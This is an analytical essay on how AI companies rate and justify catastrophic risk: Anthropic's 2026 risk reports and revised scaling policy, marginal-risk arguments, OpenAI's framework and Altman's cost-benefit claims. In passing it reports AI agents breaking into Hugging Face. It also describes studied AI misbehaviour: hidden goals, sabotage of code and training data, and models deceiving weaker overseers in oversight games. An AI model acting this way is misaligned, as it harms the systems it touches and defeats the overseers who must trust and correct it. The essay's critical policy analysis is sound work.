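Anthropic publishes an assessment of the risk from all its models together, including those that only its staff use, and plans to do so every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, was the first under a new version of its safety policy, which also changed what the company commits itself to do. It concentrates on catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic gave each of four threats a rating in words:

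- Sabotage by an AI model that has access to an organisation's important systems: "very low but not negligible".
- Research so heavily automated that it upsets the balance of power or speeds up AI beyond control: "very low".
- Known chemical or biological weapons in the hands of individuals or small groups: "very low but not negligible".
- New chemical or biological weapons made by better-equipped groups: "low", with "substantial uncertainty".

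A long argument supports each rating. For sabotage, Anthropic makes four claims about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trains them give little reason to expect dangerous goals. Tests found no such goals that the model pursued consistently. The model is not capable enough to have hidden such goals during those tests. It also has limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down and to handle long technical tasks. The report then covers eight ways sabotage might happen, including hidden flaws in computer code and tampering with the training data of later models.

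Two of the four claims depend on things the model cannot do, so this argument gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic soon noticed this. In an April update on its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors made the model dangerous, but said the same standard of work would be insufficient for more capable models.

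METR, the institute that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, reviewed the February report in May 2026 and found that one section did not support its conclusion. The rating in that section might still have been correct, but a reader who accepts METR's finding has only Anthropic's opinion to support it.

In its second report, published in August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which it had called sabotage in its first report, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

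A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company's report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its risk rating for known weapons as a result, though not above "low". It had introduced these filters for its most capable models in May 2025, so a gap of that length was almost certainly open in February 2026, when the company listed the filters among its protections and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the mistake, but the February rating had assumed a safeguard that was partly missing, and readers of the February report could not have known.

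Anthropic also said it had become less confident in its judgment on automated research because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, Axios reported. The company had built a stronger model for internal use, called Model 2, which it did not plan to release. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a measure of how well models can substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

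OpenAI paused part of its training that month, while Anthropic said that a pause was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This difference does not show which company was running the greater risk, because their models and incidents differed and neither had published a limit that would let an outsider compare them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote on X that what matters is whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that this would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally.

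### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They based the criteria on principles of risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%.

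One of the most common failings was that the companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept. Most also failed to specify which AI abilities would lead them to pause development, or to search systematically for risks nobody had thought of.

A company could object that the study's standards come from industries with a very different history. Aircraft engineers can set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour because they have decades of failure records and understand how their parts behave. An AI developer that set limits in the same way would have to make up most of the figures, which may mislead people more than admitting ignorance would. Koessler and colleagues partly share this concern, so they advise companies not to rely mainly on risk estimates yet.

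The objection explains only part of the low scores. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 52% by adopting the best practices found across the twelve frameworks. A company at the median is missing 82 points, so 34 of those are for practices that at least one AI developer already follows. Borrowed standards are a better excuse for the other 48, but even there, a company can state the highest risk it would accept without being able to measure its current risk.

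The study is also limited because it grades documents, so a company would score well for an excellent framework it ignored and badly for a short one, even if its staff were careful. OpenAI's experience with Astra fits neither case neatly, since its most expensive safeguards that summer went beyond what its framework spelled out.

### What a word such as "low" commits a company to

People read different probabilities into the same phrase. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who was in charge of such estimates, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from about 20% to 80%.

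The problem is worse when the harm is catastrophic, because risk depends on severity as well as probability. Suppose a company thinks its models have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people. Many would call that probability low, yet it amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths a year. A 1 in a million chance sounds similar, but the average is 8,000. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000 as unacceptable for an accident that kills only 100 people. Nobody can tell from the word "low" which side of that line Anthropic places its own models on.

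Anthropic partly defines the size of the harm by saying it is concerned with sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that likelihood were 1 in 1,000, such sabotage would add at least 1 in 2,000. But the company does not give the starting likelihood or the probability of the sabotage, and both are needed to work out the risk.

A company can reasonably decline to publish a single number it doesn't believe and still give a range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also deals with deep uncertainty, attaches a range to each of its standard phrases, so that "very unlikely" means a probability of no more than 10%. A range would let critics disagree with a rating and let later events count against it. Without one, Anthropic could suffer a serious incident and still say the risk had been low, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

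Even without a number, a rating can also commit a company by requiring it to act, as OpenAI's High and Critical levels do to some extent. Anthropic's ratings are not tied to action in the same way. In the summary of its February report, Anthropic reasons that the risk from each threat is low, and that its development and release of AI therefore pass a cost-benefit test for society. It does not say which rating would have changed that conclusion. Three of the four ratings were some version of "very low" at the time, so all three could rise to "low" without making the summary's claim about the risks false.

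Little depended on whether Anthropic rated alignment risk "low" or "very low". The document that accompanied Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 originally described their alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) changed the summary to "very low", in a list of edits that also covered a broken link. Seven weeks later, in its August report, the company moved its rating for misalignment back to "low". Anthropic's staff evidently regard the two phrases as different, and the public could see from the rise that the company had become more worried. But the rise did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything, and it kept using both Mythos 5 and the stronger Model 2 heavily for its own work.

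## Comparing a model's risk with the risk from competitors

A developer that cannot show that its model is safe enough can still argue that releasing it makes little difference, because other companies already sell models that are just as dangerous. This argument is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. Like the French railway rule GAMAB, it uses a comparison instead of a fixed limit, so its conclusion depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

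### One model, four baselines

Developers have not agreed on a baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some compare a model with what people can do unaided, some with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model, and some with competitors' models. The table uses invented figures to show how much the choice matters. In this example, 24 in every 1,000 people who try to make a dangerous pathogen would succeed with a new model's help.

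| Baseline | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Successes the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 14 |
| The best models of 2023 | 14 | 10 |
| The developer's own last model | 20 | 4 |
| The best rival model | 23 | 1 |

The developer could truthfully say that its model increases the danger by 140% compared with no AI, or by about 4% compared with the best rival. The 140% measures how much AI has added to the danger, while the 4% estimates what would change if this developer withheld its model. Someone who wants to know whether the total danger is acceptable needs the total itself, 24, which doesn't depend on a baseline.

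Some baselines stay fixed. OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, uses the best AI models of 2023. A baseline based on rivals' current models rises whenever a rival releases a more dangerous model.

Two models with equal abilities can also carry very different risks. Suppose the rival in the table has filters that hold successes down to 11 per 1,000. A new model of similar ability that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards would then add 13 successes, not 1. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, therefore recommends testing what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a downloadable model after modifying it. Tse and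 colleagues accept that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to find, but they note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic uses the comparison with rivals to explain why it no longer promises to stop whenever its own models become too risky. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

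- The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do.
- If one careful developer stops, others will continue without strong safeguards.
- The least careful developers will then set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
- Stopping could therefore leave the world less safe.

Anthropic says that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

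The first premise is true, but different risks combine in different ways. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model, so if the safest company withdraws its product, that person can turn to another. Accident risks inside AI companies add up, because each company that runs a dangerous model creates another chance of disaster. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of catastrophically losing control of a model. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. If one developer stops and the other four change nothing, it falls to 3.9%.

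The second premise is plausible. When OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, Anthropic said that it did not need to do the same. But the episode counts against the third premise, at least for short pauses, because OpenAI stayed in the race and released GPT-6 Astra within weeks, though a pause of several years would be different.

Even a long pause makes the world less safe only if losing the developer's safety work adds more risk than stopping removes. In the example with five developers, the loss would have to raise the risk at each of the other four from 1% to about 1.25%. That could happen if the others relied heavily on its research. Anthropic's policy makes the argument without such an estimate. It also omits the possibility that a company makes its rivals hurry by staying in the race.

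The argument also assumes that the developer remains careful. If it keeps up with its rivals by taking the same shortcuts on safety, its place among the leading developers no longer protects anyone.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". The policy set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The commitment applied to the absolute risk from Anthropic's own models, regardless of what other companies did.

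Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions to its restrictions from the start, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless and clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much less demanding condition. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

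In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the third level, which included filters against chemical and biological weapons. The same month, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It had left the fourth level and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

Version 3, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company dropped its commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards, but stronger ones it had promised, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did not match them, but now promises less and will do more if rivals do, or if it has a clear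 lead.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low, but they did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had done less than the company hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it would eventually need were more than any single company could provide. A report from the research organisation RAND had found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

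According to Williams and Freund, the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to play down its findings, because admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. This is a defect in a promise that the company enforces itself, but letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed the threshold would also have fixed it, without removing the promise.

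### What the current policy requires

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. In April, Anthropic (2026) said version 3.1 made clear that the company could still pause whenever it thought best. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, contains several rules intended to stop comparisons with rivals from hiding the total risk.

Anthropic must say when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Its regular Risk Reports must analyse the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. In that case, it must also describe the benefits it expects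 and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors, must also approve it. This adds some approvers who do not run the business day to day. But Anthropic still decides whether the industry's risk is high and how much the comparison with competitors mattered. Its first Risk Report rated every threat "low" or lower, so it did not need that comparison to justify its decision.

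The policy also includes commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
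- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay in a close race where one competitor is careless, or where Anthropic can't tell whether one is. The pressure to cut corners would also be greatest in such a race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

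### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 addresses the same problem in a short clause. Another developer might release a model that reaches OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that type of ability, but only if it:

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
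- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The clause's conditions do prevent one kind of race to the bottom. Two companies with the same clause could not take turns weakening their safeguards, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But a single company with no safeguards could allow all the others to reduce theirs to almost nothing, since almost any precaution is more protective than none.

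The clause also leaves "meaningfully" undefined. Suppose a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1% to 3%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 3.1%. That extra 0.1 percentage points would cause as many deaths on average as the same increase from 1%, even though it looks smaller beside 3%.

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside this clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the clause's three conditions to that judgment, so the comparison could influence an ordinary release without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

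### Twenty small increases

Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1%, and each new model raises it by a tenth of its current level. The first release takes it to 1.1%, which hardly seems worth an argument. After 20 releases the risk is

1% × 1.1^20 ≈ 6.7%

If the annual risk stayed at 1% for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10%, compared with about 50% if it stayed at 6.7%. Yet a rule that allowed each model to raise the risk by up to a tenth would have approved all 20 releases. The increases also grow, because each is a tenth of a bigger number, and the last adds 0.6 percentage points, six times as much as the first.

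This can happen quickly when several companies compete. Five developers that each released four models a year would reach the 20 releases in one year, and no single release would have raised the risk by more than a tenth. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can compound even when each release looks acceptable, and they advise developers to review periodically whether the trend calls for a different threshold.

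Risk need not grow this way. Better defences, such as the screening of DNA orders, can lower it between releases, and a fall of a tenth after each release would slightly more than cancel the increase. Developers would have to measure the total risk against a fixed baseline to know whether it was rising, and a cap on the total would stop the rise. With a cap of 2%, the eighth release would be the first to exceed it. Its developer could fairly complain that seven earlier models had used up the allowance, so someone with authority over all the companies would have to divide it among them.

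### When every developer makes the same comparison

The company's policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that Anthropic's own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But those risks are unavoidable only from the point of view of a single company, and a rival could treat the risks from Anthropic's models as unavoidable in the same way.

Suppose five developers sell equally capable models, and 24 in 1,000 would-be attackers succeed with any one of them, compared with 10 without AI. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would prevent no successful attacks, because attackers would switch to another. If all five withdrew, 14 fewer attackers per 1,000 would succeed. The developers' contributions add up to zero when each is measured with the other models still available, although together the five are responsible for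 all 14 additional successes.

The natural remedy is for the companies to act together. *Coordinated Pausing* asks how frontier developers could all pause if one of them discovered a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors are a modest step toward this, though they require evidence about rivals' safeguards that may be hard to get. Published risk assessments would help. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that voluntary action is not enough if the risk is large, and that the realistic answer is regulation and eventually international coordination. Williams and Freund agree that the collective problem is real, but say that a company that believes this should campaign harder for strong rules than Anthropic has.

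### What the broken promise cost

Many people had understood Anthropic's commitment to pause as binding. Williams and Freund say the company gave that impression and failed to correct it, even though a footnote stated the exception. They say some people now trust its other commitments less. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken those frameworks without adding anything to compensate.

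The old promise discouraged Anthropic from releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because everyone would have seen it break its word. Under the new policy, the company could publicly report that the risk was unacceptably high and release the model anyway, and Williams and Freund expect a much weaker reaction to this. They also think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have moved other companies or governments to act. Anthropic's difficulty with ambiguous evidence makes that less certain, because rivals might have concluded that it was wrong about the risk and taken its customers.

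Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest statement of its limits is better than a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

Openness partly replaces the promise. It lets outsiders see the risk rise but doesn't oblige anyone to stop it, and Anthropic still writes the reports and decides what to leave out. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the Trust asks for it. Since July, Anthropic has had to share the complete version of a report with at least 200 employees. Before then, the complete version went to all staff with regular clearance.

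### When the comparison is sound evidence

Comparing a model with its rivals gives good evidence of what withholding it would achieve. If tests show that a model anyone can already download gives attackers the same help, withholding the new one would prevent few attacks, and the developer might save more lives by paying for better defences. This argument requires that the rival model already exists, is available to the same people, and has safeguards that are no stronger. A forecast that somebody will release such a model next year justifies at most a shorter delay in releasing the new one, and the months of delay could be valuable to people preparing defences.

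A comparison with existing risk is much weaker evidence if the developer helped create that risk. A company that releases a dangerous model in March can't fairly cite it in September to show that its next model adds little risk. The same applies if the March release led a rival to rush out a similar product.

When a company's own conduct causes harm, comparing its risk with that of competitors only shifts blame. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because of weaknesses in OpenAI's testing, and worse security at another laboratory would not have made the break-in less harmful. A rival's carelessness also does not excuse a developer from taking an easy precaution that would prevent accidents on its own computers.

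Even a sound comparison cannot make the total risk acceptable. In the example of the five developers, each is right that it would save nobody by withdrawing alone, but anyone exposed still faces the full risk and may reasonably object to all five.

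## The argument that benefits justify the remaining risk

A developer can admit that its models will hurt people and still defend releasing them by arguing that they do far more good than harm. Sam Altman of OpenAI made this argument in several public appearances in September and October 2026. The argument is about the total good and harm that AI does, so unlike a comparison with rivals, it doesn't depend on what other companies sell.

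### What Altman said

In September, Altman told Fortune that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would let down his investors if he had to pause or stop development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). A few days later, at a conference in San Francisco, he said that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology". The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to copy aviation, where US agencies investigate accidents so that the whole industry can learn from them. He named loss of control over AI and too much power in too few hands as two great dangers (Constantin, 2026, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*).

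In October Sam Altman told Politico that the world should accept some bad things for the sake of AI's benefits and of "people having the agency". Sunil (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* that he would not give up wide access in return for a promise of no major hacks, no misuse and no scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad. Some people would rather have one laboratory hold the technology and share out the gains. Altman called that "a completely unacceptable trade-off", Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. But he excluded "the really catastrophic risk". Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying that people should accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand".

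These remarks fit together into an argument with four premises:

- Preventing all misuse of AI would require severe restrictions on who can use it.
- The benefits of wide access are much greater than the ordinary harms.
- People can tell bounded risks from catastrophic ones, and can accept the first while refusing the second.
- Those exposed to the ordinary harms share in the benefits, or have a say in the decision.

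If all four premises are true, society has good reason to accept the bounded risks. Altman did not state the last premise, but without it the argument would justify a company harming one group to benefit another, as the power station did when it endangered a village to supply a distant city.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic made a similar argument in its Risk Report of February 2026. It rated the risk from each of its priority threats as low and concluded that developing and releasing its models passed a "societal cost-benefit test". Most of the benefits it lists come from its position as a leading AI company. It gives nonprofits discounts of 70 to 75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its connectors to scientific tools and literature in the previous four weeks. It also publishes safety methods that other developers can adopt, and it believes that building leading models makes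 it more credible when it warns governments about AI.

The report doesn't estimate the size of these benefits or of the risks, so readers can't check the result of the test. It also doesn't identify which benefits require the newest and riskiest models. A charity could get a discount on an older model, for example. Anthropic says that it would not preserve its position "at all costs", and that the benefits will matter more to its reasoning if the risks rise. The lack of figures would matter most then, because when both are vague, a benefit can seem to outweigh almost any risk.

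In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which required it to tell investors what could go wrong. The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company warned its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic also presents the offering as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. A month earlier, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would word such a warning, after an Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%.

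The warning does not contradict the February ratings, because companies list remote dangers in these filings as well as likely ones. But it lets investors decide whether the likely profit is worth the risk, and decline to buy if it isn't. Someone who has never heard of the filing is exposed to the same runaway model without owning shares or having a chance to decline the risk.

### Alternatives to zero misuse

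Altman is right that preventing all misuse would require severe restrictions, since a request for a phishing email can look just like an honest request. But few people are asking for zero misuse. Developers are usually deciding whether to add one more safeguard, and knowing the total benefit of AI helps very little with that decision.

Suppose, with invented figures, that wide access to a model brings a country £100 billion a year in benefits and £2 billion in losses from scams. Banning the model would cost the country a net £98 billion a year. Suppose also that an identity check on new accounts would cost £100 million a year and stop half the scams. The check would save £1 billion a year, ten times its cost. The developer could argue against a ban on the grounds that the benefits outweigh the harms, but that wouldn't justify refusing the check.

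Rules can also restrict the companies that build AI without shutting out its users. In aviation, Altman's own example, anyone can buy a plane ticket, but a manufacturer must satisfy the regulator before its aircraft carries passengers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a regulator, modelled on the US aviation agency, that could require tests and block or reverse a model's release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Altman told Politico that he prefers a "lighter touch", and praised aviation mainly for how it learns from accidents. Anthropic replied to his criticism by pointing out that its proposed rules cover only frontier models, Stanciuc reported.

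OpenAI already limits who may use the most advanced hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, so Altman and his critics disagree less about whether to restrict AI than about how much to restrict it and who should decide.

### More good uses than bad ones

Altman may well be right that people use AI for good far more often than for harm, but the number of good uses is a poor measure of benefit. Suppose a model performs 1,000 helpful tasks for every scam, and each task saves someone £5 worth of time, for a total of £5,000. The model does more harm than good if the typical scam costs its victim £20,000, but ten times as much good as harm if the typical scam costs £500.

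The comparison should also count only the benefits and harms that AI adds. AI gives a little convenience to a student who would have found the same explanation in a textbook, and it adds no harm when a criminal would have sent the same email anyway. But some of the added benefits could be enormous. A drug that reached patients five years earlier because of AI might save more lives than all AI-assisted scams ruin. Altman's claim is therefore plausible, but he gave Politico a prediction rather than an estimate, and it could be true of a homework assistant but not of a tool that finds security flaws.

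### One model with both kinds of risk

Altman's distinction between bounded and catastrophic risk is easiest to apply when the two risks come from different systems. At worst, a chatbot that gives advice about insulin can do terrible harm to a family, but it can't end civilisation, so a hospital could accept its risk without accepting any risk of catastrophe.

The risks of a general-purpose model are harder to divide by severity, because the same skill can cause harm on very different scales. The ability to find a flaw in a browser can help an engineer repair it, a thief empty a bank account, or a hostile group shut down a power grid. Altman listed "major hacks" among the harms he would not give up wide access to prevent. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats a hack that does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm. Altman did not say at what point a major hack becomes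 catastrophic.

If large attacks are rarer versions of small ones, accepting more small attacks means accepting more large ones. Suppose criminals use a model to carry out 1,000 attacks a year that each do at least £1 million of damage, and attacks become ten times rarer each time the damage grows tenfold. On average, one attack a year would then do at least £1 billion of damage, and one a century at least £100 billion. If wider access doubled the number of attacks of every size, the yearly chance of an attack in that largest group would rise from about 1% to 2%.

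Real attacks may not follow this pattern. The largest attacks might require skills or resources that wider access doesn't provide, and developers can aim safeguards at the worst outcomes. For example, a filter against help with biological weapons affects almost no other use. Developers can therefore partly separate the two kinds of risk, but doing so takes work, and they have to show that they have succeeded.

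The other half of Altman's limit, that people should accept only the risks they "understand", is hard to meet. OpenAI ranked the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in as less dangerous than its other work, so it had misunderstood that risk. Sunil reports that Altman says no laboratory has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values. If so, a developer can't be confident that the harm from its next, more capable model will stay bounded. Altman can reply without contradicting himself that this is why he would be willing to pause, but a pause would help only if developers recognised the danger in time.

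### People who cannot refuse

In Douglas, Lacey and Howard's (2025) terms, OpenAI's leaders both make decisions about the risk from its models and benefit from it. A paying user benefits and is exposed to the risk, but can close the account if the risk seems too high. A pensioner who has never used a chatbot but loses her savings to an AI-written scam is only exposed. She never agreed to any terms of service and can't stop criminals from emailing her.

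She may still benefit indirectly, perhaps because AI helped her doctor or made her bank better at spotting fraud. In Hansson's theory, such benefits could make the risk fair if she gains from the system as a whole. But somebody would have to check that people like her do gain, since a positive total across everyone isn't enough.

Sunil reports two criticisms of Altman's October interview that raise different parts of this problem. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to "a handful of tech oligarchs" making the decision for everyone else. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, summarised Altman's message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". Sharing the profits more widely would partly answer Marcus, but not DeSantis, whose complaint would stand even if OpenAI had judged the risks correctly. Douglas and colleagues allow for complaints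 like his by distinguishing wrongs from harms. For example, a reckless driver who hits nobody has still done wrong, despite causing no harm.

Altman's appeal to "agency" makes this more awkward for him. Access to AI benefits users by giving them more power over their own lives, but a company takes some agency away from bystanders when it exposes them to a risk they would refuse. There are too many bystanders for each to give consent, so the nearest substitute is a decision by a body that answers to them, such as a legislature. When Altman spoke, the US Congress had not yet passed a law on AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Florida had instead asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

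### What the public says it would accept

Surveys give some idea of whether people would accept AI's risks in exchange for its benefits. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted in 2024. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Another 43% of the public expected it to harm them. The people who build AI are therefore more likely than most to find its risks worth taking, and may misjudge how other people see the trade-off.

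In 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, was chosen by 80%, while 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup did not mention what people might lose by waiting. A choice between safety rules and an earlier cancer treatment might have divided them more evenly.

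The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the same year. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose system carries no risk, so requiring proof of safety could amount to a permanent ban. Some respondents may have meant that, while others probably wanted evidence like that required for a new medicine.

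The answers to these questions show that many Americans want more caution than they think they are getting. But none of the questions required a numerical answer, so a developer can't use them to learn whether the public would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster or only 1 in a million. If pollsters did ask for a number, people who had never thought about such small probabilities might give answers that changed with the wording.

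### How much catastrophic risk is too much

Altman rejects catastrophic risk but has not said how low its probability must be. According to Sunil, Altman told Fortune that he would not accept a 10% chance of AI killing people this decade, and insisted that OpenAI would never take such a risk. He presumably meant a catastrophe, since he accepts that ordinary accidents will happen. Almost everyone would reject a 10% chance, but even a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

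The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has suggested a much stricter limit in talks and interviews, of about 1 in 100 million a year for human extinction. He reasons from nuclear power, where regulators already demand very low probabilities for far less serious accidents. At Russell's limit, the risk of extinction from AI would equal an average of 80 deaths a year. Britain's nuclear regulator sets its lower level at 1 in 10 million a year for an accident that kills 100 people. Russell's limit is only ten times stricter, for an event that would kill 80 million times as many.

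Applying such a limit requires an estimate of the risk. The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed in 2025 that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a very powerful AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, where some scientists feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of this had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, later rejected this story and said they had shown that ignition was impossible.

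*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues in Tegmark's group, tested whether a weaker AI can keep a stronger one under control. Models played four games in which one tried to deceive or outwit its overseer. The players were rated on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should score about ten times as many points as the opponent. When the overseer was 400 points weaker, it succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game and 9 to 14% of the time in the other three, one of which involved finding flaws hidden in computer code. Success rates fell further as the systems got stronger.

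Tegmark put the Compton constant above 90% for a race to build AI that matches human abilities. That figure is a judgment that draws on his group's experiments, which measured oversight only in games. Estimating the fate of the world from those results requires assumptions about how large the gap in ability will be, how closely the games resemble real oversight, and whether people would run a system they knew they couldn't oversee. If several companies had to publish such a calculation, however, outsiders could at least see which assumptions made the companies' estimates differ.

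Other estimates rest on judgment alone. Elon Musk has put the probability of doom at 10 to 20%, and Amodei at 10 to 25%, according to Shontell. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment science lead whose estimate Semafor noted, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considers current models low-risk. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, said in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. In a larger 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 researchers gave a median estimate of 5% that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

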